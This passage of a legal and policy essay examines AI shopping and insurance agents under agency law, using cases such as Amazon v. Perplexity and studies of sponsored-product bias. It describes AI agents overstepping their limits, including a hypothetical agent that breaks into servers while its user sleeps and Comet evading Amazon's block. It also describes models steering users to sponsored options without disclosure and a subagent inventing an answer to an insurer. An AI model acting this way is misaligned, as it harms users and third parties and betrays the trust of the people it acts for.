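Kolt's main example is an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform" within a few months from an investment of $100,000, which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed as a test of AI ability. The user has expressly authorised the agent to trade with the $100,000. That authority includes incidental acts such as opening a seller's account, ordering stock and paying for advertising. It does not include selling counterfeit goods, and the agent's duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones. Borrowing another $100,000 would exceed the investment the user specified.

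It is harder to say how much risk the agent may take. A user who demands a tenfold return in a few months must expect some risk of losing the money, but wouldn't necessarily accept a single bet on one product. Kolt observes that a simple rule against illegal conduct helps but subtler rules of interpretation are probably necessary. Here, the user's answers to a few questions about risk, products and whose name to trade under would settle most later decisions. The agent could ask these questions before spending anything, since asking before each order would defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

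The second case is real. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that an AI agent asked to find cheap eggs had bought a dozen for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai discuss it as a problem of implied authority. A shopper has implied authority to get groceries at the best price, but after an outbreak of bird flu it may be unclear whether to pay a high price or do without. That question would apply if the user had asked the agent to buy eggs. The user had only asked it to find them, so a purchase at any price went beyond the instruction, just as deleting went beyond Emily's request for suggestions. A compulsory confirmation would have blocked the payment, but a typical grocery budget would not have, because the amount was only about $31.

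The third case is a hypothetical from IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that draws on a group of Singapore lawyers. Alice uses an AI agent as a personal assistant. She has given it a link to an online document with her personal data and card details, including a payment limit. With every task, she tells it to ask before any sensitive or high-impact action, unless she has explicitly said otherwise. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for registration at midnight. At midnight, the service that stores the document is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the storage company's servers to get the data and exposes other customers' documents. Its chain of thought shows that it classed the break-in as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

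Of the three cases, this is the easiest to decide on authority. Alice had expressly told the agent to ask first, and no reasonable person would infer from a request to join a class that she wanted a crime committed. She had allowed the agent to use the data, but only through the link. The paper mainly uses the case to examine liability, but it also shows a weakness in relying on the agent to ask questions. The agent recognised that it should ask, then treated the lack of an answer as permission. It needed a rule that if the user can't be reached, it should take the course that is easiest to undo, which here meant missing the class. The break-in seems less far-fetched after July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked into the platform Hugging Face during a security test, as Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* recounts.

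The case would be harder to judge if the document had been available and the class had cost $40. Alice had told the agent to check before any purchase, and signing up meant paying. But she had also chosen a task that it would carry out while she slept, so she probably meant it to pay. The agent could have removed the doubt by asking her when she gave the instruction, and an agent that planned ahead would have seen the need to ask.

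### Subagents

Under agency law, an agent generally may not pass the work on, because the principal chose this particular agent. Kolt sets out two exceptions from the commentary to section 3.15. An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal's words or actions give it good reason to believe that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen circumstances, if it can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. Dana's renewal was not an emergency, but she might have consented by accepting terms of service that mentioned subagents, or by using a product that openly advertised them.

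It also matters who runs the subagent. In law a subagent, like an agent, has to be a person. If the deployer is Dana's agent and starts a second copy of its own program, it is arguably using another tool rather than delegating. But if it sends the form to another company's service, that company could be a subagent, and it now has Dana's address and claims history even though she never chose it. Under section 3.15 the appointing agent remains responsible to the principal for what a subagent does, so the deployer couldn't excuse itself by blaming the other company.

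Each time an AI agent hands work on, it writes a new instruction, which is as incomplete as any other. If each handover has a 90 percent chance of preserving a given unstated wish of the user's, the chance that the wish survives three handovers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School quoted by Harvard Magazine, expects AI agents to spread single tasks over thousands of subagents, making it hard to reconstruct who decided what. He suggests that high-risk AI agents without a clear owner carry a digital tag stating, among other things, their permissions and authority. A similar tag could help with ordinary subagents by passing the limits of the task down the chain in a fixed form, so that no agent would have to paraphrase them.

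Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the user, but doesn't settle the question. Under section 3.15, a human subagent is an agent of both the appointing agent and the original principal, and so owes duties to both. Copying Dana on every message between programs would give her too much to read. But if everything goes through the first AI agent, its summary can leave out what she most needs to know, as happened with most of the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' experiment with subagents. It would be sensible to send routine results to the appointing agent, and to send Dana, word for word, any statement made in her name and any departure from her instruction.

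The statement about water damage would have been one of these. The subagent had authority to answer the insurer's questions from the information it had received, but not to make up an answer, since no reasonable agent could believe that Dana wanted to give her insurer false information. If the first AI agent had passed on the address and the price limit but not the claims history, the subagent should have sent the question back to that agent. If the answer wasn't in the old policy or Dana's emails, the first agent should have asked her.

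## When the agent's acts bind the user towards others

Dana's insurer knew nothing about her instruction to the AI agent. It received a completed application, a payment of $1,140 and a statement that the house had no history of water damage, and it issued a policy. Her instruction determines what she can claim from whoever acted for her, but other rules determine whether the policy and the statement bind her towards the insurer. Those rules protect people who deal with an agent without knowing what the principal told it.

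### Apparent authority

An agent has apparent authority to bind a principal when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has that authority. Suppose a shop owner privately tells a new clerk not to sell anything for more than $500. A customer who buys a $700 watch from the clerk can keep it, because the owner put the clerk behind the counter and the customer had no way of knowing about the limit.

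Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the third party's belief that the agent has authority must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, adds that apparent agency can never arise solely from what the supposed agent does. A program's message that it may spend $5,000 is therefore not enough to establish its authority. But giving the program an account, a card and a password is conduct by the user, and a third party may infer authority from it.

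Under section 2.05, someone who carelessly lets others believe that an actor is dealing on her account can also be liable to a person who relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority (section 3.11). If Dana cancels the task but never tells an insurer that has already dealt with her AI agent, the insurer may reasonably continue to treat the agent as authorised.

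Dana's ignorance of how the AI agent did the task doesn't affect whether its acts bind her. A court would ask what she appeared to allow and what the insurer could reasonably believe. The usual justification is that the principal chose the agent and could have told the third party about any limits on the agent's authority. This reasoning fits a shop owner better than Dana, who can't supervise the program, but the insurer is even less able to supervise it.

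An insurer can probably assume that whoever applies for a policy has authority to accept its standard terms. That assumption would be less reasonable if the application requested $2 million of cover for a $200,000 house, or if the answers changed each time the insurer asked. Third parties who know they are dealing with an AI agent should arguably double-check unusual answers, since AI agents sometimes make things up, but courts have not yet settled on a standard.

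The doctrine also requires the third party to know that an agent is involved. If the AI agent fills in a web form as Dana, the insurer believes it is dealing with Dana herself and forms no belief about anyone's authority. In that case, the rules on electronic contracts matter more.

### Ratification

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the definition of ratification in section 4.01(1), "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The law then treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify in words, or by conduct that others can reasonably take as consent.

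For ratification, the principal's ignorance does matter. Under section 4.06, a ratification made "without knowledge of material facts" does not bind a person who was unaware that she lacked this knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another jury instruction, seems even stricter because it requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events.

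DeMott explains in *Ratification* that consent after the fact has to be more specific than consent beforehand. A principal can authorise an agent in very general terms, but an open-ended approval of whatever the agent has done ratifies nothing. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a lawyer settled his client's accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. A Colorado court held that keeping it did not clearly ratify the settlement, because nothing he signed indicated that taking the money would count as approval.

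Silence is also weak evidence of consent, even from a principal who knows all the material facts. It is stronger evidence if earlier dealings have led the third party to treat silence as approval, or if the principal keeps a benefit that the agent obtained. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an old treatise, a seller ratifies an agent's sale by accepting money that could only have come from it, but delivering goods in line with the agent's contract counts as ratification only if the seller knew about the contract.

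### Does accepting the result approve the means?

Dana kept the policy after reading the report, but she did not know about the flood exclusion or the statement about water damage. Both are plainly material, so section 4.06 seems to protect her.

But the section protects only people who are unaware that they lack knowledge. Under the Restatement's commentary, a court can find that a principal took the risk if she knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but approved the act without investigating. Users of AI agents generally know that they haven't seen how the agent did the work. An insurer could argue that anyone who accepts the result of an opaque task has taken this risk.

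Under that argument, section 4.06 would almost never apply, because clients of human brokers also know that they didn't hear every phone call. A more sensible test would be whether something Dana had received pointed to the particular fact she missed. The policy document in her inbox disclosed the flood exclusion, so a court might well hold her to the exclusion. Nothing pointed to the statement about water damage, unless the insurer sent her a copy of the application with the policy.

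A fuller report would therefore help Dana in practice but weaken her legal position. If the report showed her the exclusion and she kept the policy, she would probably have ratified the policy. Deployers and insurers would then have a reason to send long documents that few users would read, and courts would have to decide whether a user counts as knowing a fact that appears on page 40.

Once Dana knows everything, she can ratify only the whole transaction, under section 4.07. Otherwise, DeMott explains, a principal could accept a deal and disown the means by which the agent obtained the other side's consent. Dana would presumably like to keep her fire cover and withdraw the statement about water damage, but the insurer may have set its price based on that statement. An informed decision to keep the policy would therefore also approve the means of getting it. It would not obviously approve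 separate wrongs the agent committed along the way. If the assistant that broke into a storage company's servers had got Alice into her class, her attending the class would hardly ratify the break-in.

A user who ratifies the agent's act towards the insurer may still have a claim against the deployer. As DeMott points out, principals sometimes ratify only to avoid a greater loss, and the law tends to limit how far ratifying weakens their claims against the agent.

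### Contracts made by programs

Ratification also requires somebody who acted, or claimed to act, as the principal's agent. If the AI agent is only Dana's tool, there may be no such person. American contract law avoids this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts that programs make. It calls such a program an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense.

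Section 14 provides that two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Dana therefore can't avoid the policy merely because no human read it before the purchase. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because a program helped form it, if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

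Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person", which gives little guidance when a program chose the words. The official commentary attributes the record to the user anyway, because a tool has "no independent volition of its own" and whoever employs it is therefore responsible for the results. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they also foresaw software that might learn from experience and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

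Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's program and the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. If her own AI agent orders 11, she has made no error in dealing with the seller's program, so the ordinary law of mistake applies.

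The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a United Nations template that countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. Because of the second condition, an error still binds the user if the other party had no reason to suspect it.

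The European Law Institute, a private organisation of lawyers that proposes legislation, has written model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. The rules also start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer, but they preserve her rights under consumer law even though a program did the shopping. If Dana lived in Europe, she would normally have 14 days to withdraw from an insurance policy bought online, but this would help her only if she noticed the flood exclusion in time.

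### Whose knowledge counts: *Quoine v. B2C2*

When two programs make a contract, a court sometimes has to decide what somebody knew. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program.

In April 2017, after Quoine changed some passwords, its own trading program lost access to outside market prices and stopped placing orders, soon leaving hardly any offers on the exchange. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and automatically closed their positions at the best price on offer, which came from B2C2. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for when its program lacked market data. This was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04, and B2C2 received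 some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken, a defence that depends on what the other side knew. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

The majority, four of the five judges, looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept an offer at 10, and had set out to exploit this. They found that he had not. They also considered that any mistake concerned how the exchange worked, not the terms of the trades. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

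Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not have kept the profit.

The majority's approach works for a fixed program, because Boonen had personally chosen the number 10 and could explain why. The judge at first instance, Simon Thorley, said of such programs, "They have no mind of their own," and left open how the law might treat artificial intelligence. In Dana's case, nobody chose the words "no history of water damage" on her application. The developer's engineers had never heard of her house, the deployer's staff had written only general instructions, and Dana knew the house but not the answer. A court looking for the programmer's knowledge in such cases would usually find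 none, and companies could improve their legal position by keeping people away from the details.

Mance's test transfers more easily because it depends on how the transaction would look to an honest person, not on whether anyone thought about it beforehand. But it only covers mistakes that are visible from outside, such as a price 250 times too high. It wouldn't cover a mistaken "no" to a question about water damage, because insurers see that answer every day.

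### A user's permission and a platform's refusal: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A third party may refuse to deal with an AI agent even when the agent has its user's full permission. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. According to The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity also chose not to send the label that would have told Amazon an AI agent was active and let Amazon block it.

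Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising, which AI agents don't see.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordering it to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier hacking case, and on the fact that Perplexity had continued after a cease-and-desist letter. On her reading, the platform's refusal could override the user's permission. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect.

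On 4 August 2026 that court threw out the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable.

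The court held that Perplexity was unlikely to be the one who had accessed Amazon's systems, so the hacking claim against it would probably fail. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. A footnote left Amazon free to control access "via private terms of service" with its users. The court also left other claims open, and noted that the result might differ for a company that controlled its AI agent more closely or whose servers contacted Amazon directly. Many AI agents run entirely on the deployer's computers, so their deployers can't rely much on the ruling.

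If the user is the one who enters the site, she may also be the one who breaks its terms. In his comments below McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. An insurer's terms might similarly prohibit automated applications, and Dana could breach them without having seen them.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Around the same time, it began to block Meta's Muse, according to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Muse users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin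 observes that both moves rely on contract law, the route the footnote had left open, rather than on hacking law.

In early December the trial judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided whether a platform's terms can keep out an AI agent that the account holder has chosen.

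### Payments

If an AI agent buys something the user didn't want, she may ask her bank, rather than the seller, for her money back. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers out of her bank account, including debit card payments. If someone steals her card and she tells the bank within two business days, she loses at most $50.

A purchase that the consumer did not want may still count as authorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if it is made by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. A transfer by someone to whom she gave her card or access code does not qualify, unless she has already told the bank that this person's authority has ended. According to the official commentary, a consumer who lends her card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more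 than she allowed.

Suppose Dana's AI agent had ignored her limit and paid $1,500 with her debit card. Her chances of getting the money back under Regulation E seem poor, whether the program is her tool or the deployer made the payment. The bank can argue in the first case that she made the payment herself, and in the second she had given the deployer access. She also received a policy, which looks like a benefit. Her chances should be better if criminals had taken over the AI agent through instructions hidden on a web page, because someone she never trusted would then have caused the payment, though the regulation was not written with that situation in mind.

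Payment companies are trying to replace such arguments with proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", digitally signed statements of what the user approved. The user's device signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one figure, the check fails. Users who are present for the purchase sign the final basket and price. Otherwise, they sign conditions in advance, such as "home insurance, at most $1,200, by Friday", and the AI agent presents this mandate when it buys.

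A mandate also affects apparent authority. It comes from the principal herself, so the seller can rely on it instead of inferring what the AI agent may do. But a seller who has seen a limit of $1,200 can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $1,500. This protects the user as long as the seller receives the limit and not just a confirmation that the payment is valid.

A mandate can't prove authority for anything it leaves out. Dana's would have contained her price but nothing about floods, so the policy she got would have passed every check. A signature on the final basket would only show that she tapped "approve", which is weak evidence of consent once approval fatigue has set in. Signatures would be more useful on statements of fact, since an insurer could require Dana herself to sign the answer about water damage.

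### The statement about water damage

None of these rules gives Dana flood cover, because the insurer never sold her a policy that included it. If the AI agent had no authority to accept the exclusion, and the insurer had no good reason to think it did, she may be able to cancel the policy and recover her premium.

Because of the false statement, Dana could also lose the cover she does have, such as for fire. American insurers can often cancel a policy retroactively over a false answer that mattered to their decision. Some states require an intent to deceive, but in others an innocent error can be enough.

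The statement probably counts as Dana's. If the insurer knew that someone was applying on her behalf, it could reasonably assume that they were allowed to answer its questions. If it thought it was dealing with Dana herself, the answer is hers under the reasoning behind UETA because she used the tool. Section 10 of UETA doesn't help her, since the error came from her own side's program. Article 8 of the Model Law, if it applied, would help only if the insurer should have realised that she didn't expect this answer. It might have realised this if its files showed that it had once paid her for a burst pipe.

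Whether Dana lied is a separate question. Suppose she knew about the pipe but not about the AI agent's answer, and the agent had no information about the pipe. Under the reasoning of *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), an English case, she did not lie. There, a homeowner knew that his bungalow had serious structural problems, and his estate agent, who did not know, assured the buyers that it was sound. The court refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's words to find fraud, because neither man had been dishonest.

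The case is harder if Dana had recently bought the house and didn't know about the pipe, but the AI agent had opened a surveyor's report in her inbox that mentioned it. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, what an agent knows about matters relevant to his duties generally counts as the principal's knowledge. If the deployer is Dana's agent, a court would have to decide whether the deployer "knew" something that only its software had processed. If the court found that it did, Dana might be treated as knowing about the pipe even though no person on her side had read the report.

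British law is more favourable to consumers here. Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, the customer has to take reasonable care not to give false information, and if she took that care, the insurer has no remedy. If she was merely careless, the insurer may reduce the claim in proportion to the shortfall in the premium. If the true answer would have raised the premium from $1,140 to $1,520, it would pay 75 percent of the claim. The dispute would then be about whether it is reasonable to let an AI agent answer an insurer's questions without checking the answers. That may depend on how the deployer advertised the agent and whether the agent showed her the form.

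If Dana corrects the false answer as soon as she discovers it, she can still say that it was never hers. If she instead keeps the policy and says nothing, the insurer can argue that she has ratified the answer, because she now knows the material facts.

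## Loyalty: whose interests the agent serves

Dana's complaint about the commission is that the AI agent may have chosen the insurer because it paid the deployer. She can make this complaint even though the AI agent kept to her price and the insurer was free to pay the deployer. The law handles such complaints through the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests before its own and those of others.

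### What the duty forbids

Under section 8.01 of the Restatement, an agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". Kolt lists four prohibitions that make this duty more specific.

| Section | What an agent may not do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Profit from a deal made for the principal | A buyer's agent gets goods for $9,000, bills her $10,000 and keeps the difference |
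| 8.03 | Support the other side in the deal | A broker negotiates Dana's premium while the insurer pays him to keep it high |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help her competitors | Someone hired to find premises for a bakery rents the best site for his own |
| 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for himself or others | A broker tells insurers the most that Dana would pay |

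The first example comes from Riedl and Desai. The buyer had been willing to spend $10,000, so she got what she wanted at a price she accepted, but the agent still breached his duty. An agent who makes a secret profit normally has to hand it over, even if the principal lost nothing. However, Section 8.06 permits otherwise forbidden conduct if the principal consents, provided that the agent has told her the material facts and deals fairly with her.

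### Obedience, competence and honesty

An agent can follow instructions, do the job competently and tell the truth, yet still be disloyal. Suppose a human broker searches the whole market and buys Dana a policy for $1,140, which is under her limit, although another insurer offers the same cover for $1,100. He then tells her truthfully that he chose the more expensive policy for its commission.

The broker can also breach any one of the other duties alone. If Dana names an insurer and he chooses another because he thinks it will suit her better, he is disobedient but loyal. If he overlooks the flood exclusion and has no stake in the sale, he is incompetent. If he finds her the best policy after collecting four quotes but claims to have collected fifteen, he is dishonest, even though the lie leaves her no worse off.

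Using a better model should reduce an AI agent's mistakes, but it may not make the agent more loyal. If the deployer wants the agent to favour a partner, a better model may help it make the partner's policy sound more attractive.

### Disloyalty without self-interest

People usually betray those they work for because they want something for themselves. Kolt argues that AI agents can be disloyal even without such a motive. Private companies develop the most advanced agents for profit, so an agent may serve the company's interests instead of the user's. For example, the company can use what a user confides to write personalised marketing or train new models, neither of which the user asked for.

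A company's interests can affect an AI agent through its training, its standing instructions or the list of products it receives. This suggests a way to test for disloyalty without working out the model's goals. An evaluator can keep the user's request and the available products the same, change only what the company stands to gain, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

In Kolt's view, a general duty of loyalty would also make instructions shorter. Without one, Dana would have had to tell the AI agent to ignore commissions, advertising deals, the deployer's own insurance products and anything else that might tempt a company.

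### Where the conflicts come from

AI agents already encounter paid content in the tools they use. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. They found evidence of paid content on only 0.57 percent of them. Most of the advertising whose origin they could trace came from the companies running the servers, usually as unlabelled affiliate links, which earn the company a commission when someone buys. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not test servers that require a login.

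Users had little chance of recognising the advertisements that did occur. Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Even a labelled advertisement reaches the AI agent as text, so the user sees the label only if the agent repeats it.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month versions. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI promised to label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the answers. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found ChatGPT does place them below the answer. That separation is harder to keep when an AI agent buys the product, because the user may see only one option.

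User data creates a conflict because the facts that help an AI agent shop well also help sellers charge more. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can draw conclusions about a customer from the description of herself that she gives her AI agent. If Dana's AI agent tells an insurer that she will pay up to $1,200, she is unlikely to get an offer of $1,000. An AI agent may reveal such information by mistake. If the deployer sells it, the deployer does what section 8.05 forbids.

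Some companies that offer agents also have their own products to sell. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives Amazon as an example. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on the customer's shopping history and audio data. Amazon has a reason to favour its own goods and its advertisers, and doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs them against alternatives. The brief shows a conflict of interest but gives no evidence that Amazon has acted on it.

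### When the deployer's instructions favour a sponsor

In the most direct experiment, Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026) had 23 language models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The standing instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour airlines that paid the site. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the results.

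Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues also gave the models exact figures for the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted the choices to an equation:

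log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. α measures the model's general lean towards the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the user's extra cost relative to her wealth, and γ its sensitivity to the commission. Most models had a strong general lean towards the sponsor and also responded to the user's extra cost, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission.

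This fits Kolt's argument. A human broker motivated by personal gain would push harder for a 20 percent commission than for a 1 percent one. Many of the models favoured the sponsor largely regardless of the commission, as one would expect if they were acting on the deployer's wishes and had no stake of their own. The evidence is imperfect, because a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor can hardly do so more often when the commission rises.

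In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. When it reasoned before answering, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers found no false statements by any model about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average, an omission that checking their statements for errors would have missed.

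The View from the Wing blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the study shows only that models follow instructions, which is normally desirable, and not that any real product steers its users. It is right that the study didn't show steering in a real product, and this limits what the study can show about products on sale. But following instructions can still harm users, because instructions are one of the main ways a deployer can make an agent serve the deployer's interests, and in the study a gentle instruction was often enough.

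Obedience does not explain everything the models did. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, most favoured the customer more, though often not completely. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsor more often than before, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. That looks like a failure of competence, because the instruction matched the customer's interest.

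A test with payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans, also fails to separate poor judgment from disloyalty. The models were told to promote certain lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", and the user was in serious financial trouble. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1 percent of trials, but every other model tested did so in at least 60 percent. The answers alone don't show whether a model sincerely thought such a loan would help or took advantage of the user's distress to benefit the sponsor.

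In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models, including ten openly available ones that Wu and colleagues had not tested. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 percent. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53 percent to zero. So the models could compare the flights fairly, and their earlier recommendations did not come from an inability to identify the cheaper one.

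Such a table would help Dana only if she asked for it and read it before the purchase. It would also cover only the options the AI agent had found. If the agent never contacted the insurers that pay no commission, even a neutral table would leave them out.

### Poor judgment and sellers' tricks

Other experiments show AI agents choosing badly when nobody on their own side gains from it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operated websites through the screen, as a person would. Design features meant to push people towards a choice, known as nudges, strongly influenced the models. Extra reasoning changed which kinds of nudge worked but did not remove the effect.

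An item's position in a list also affects whether an agent chooses it. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents search more extensively than people but tend to skip products in the middle of a list, though less so when they reason more. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Columbia University researchers randomised the positions and labels of products in a mock online shop. Position strongly affected what agents bought, and sellers could gain sales by rewording their descriptions, but agents were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, customers' agents favoured the first offer so strongly that a fast reply helped a seller far more than a good product did.

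Some biases have no commercial cause. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that models prefer information from certain sources, sometimes regardless of its content and even when told not to.

A user who overpays because her AI agent took the first offer has reason to complain about its competence. If a seller deceived the agent, she may also have a complaint against the seller. Neither case involves disloyalty, because nobody with a duty to her put another interest ahead of hers. The deployer can become disloyal once it knows about the weakness. If it discovers that the agent usually picks the first product in a list, and then sells the first place to an insurer, it profits from the flaw at the user's expense.

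### What disclosure can do

The least intrusive remedy is to tell users about conflicts of interest. The 2020 paper *AI loyalty* defines an AI system as loyal to the degree that its designers minimise such conflicts, make them transparent and put users' interests first.

There is a good case for disclosing commissions. Disclosure costs the deployer almost nothing, lets users who don't mind a commission keep a free service, and gives competitors a chance to advertise that they take none. It also helps people who never read the notice, because journalists and consumer groups can compare what companies disclose.

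AI models that promote sponsored products may change what users choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search engine with sponsored placement picked a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time, barely more than the 20 percent expected from random choice. When an AI model promoted the sponsored books in conversation, people picked one 61.2 percent of the time. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect.

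The result is discouraging, though people might take a label more seriously when spending $1,140 of their own money than when choosing a free book. Maier and colleagues' tables worked much better, but they changed what models recommended, whereas the labels had to change what people chose. One possible reason is that a table shows the user the cheaper flight, while a label only gives her grounds for suspicion. Dana would learn more from "Another insurer offers flood cover for $1,180" than from "We may receive a commission".

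Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure works only if the customer has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if she dislikes the terms. With an AI agent, she may never see the options it rejected, or may have let it act without asking her.

Better design could solve part of the problem. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid item carry a machine-readable note giving the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason the item was selected and the link's destination. The user's software could show this note directly, so the user would see the sponsorship even if the model left it out, as most models did in the flight experiments. The notes could still be false, so someone would have to check them.

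### Stronger remedies

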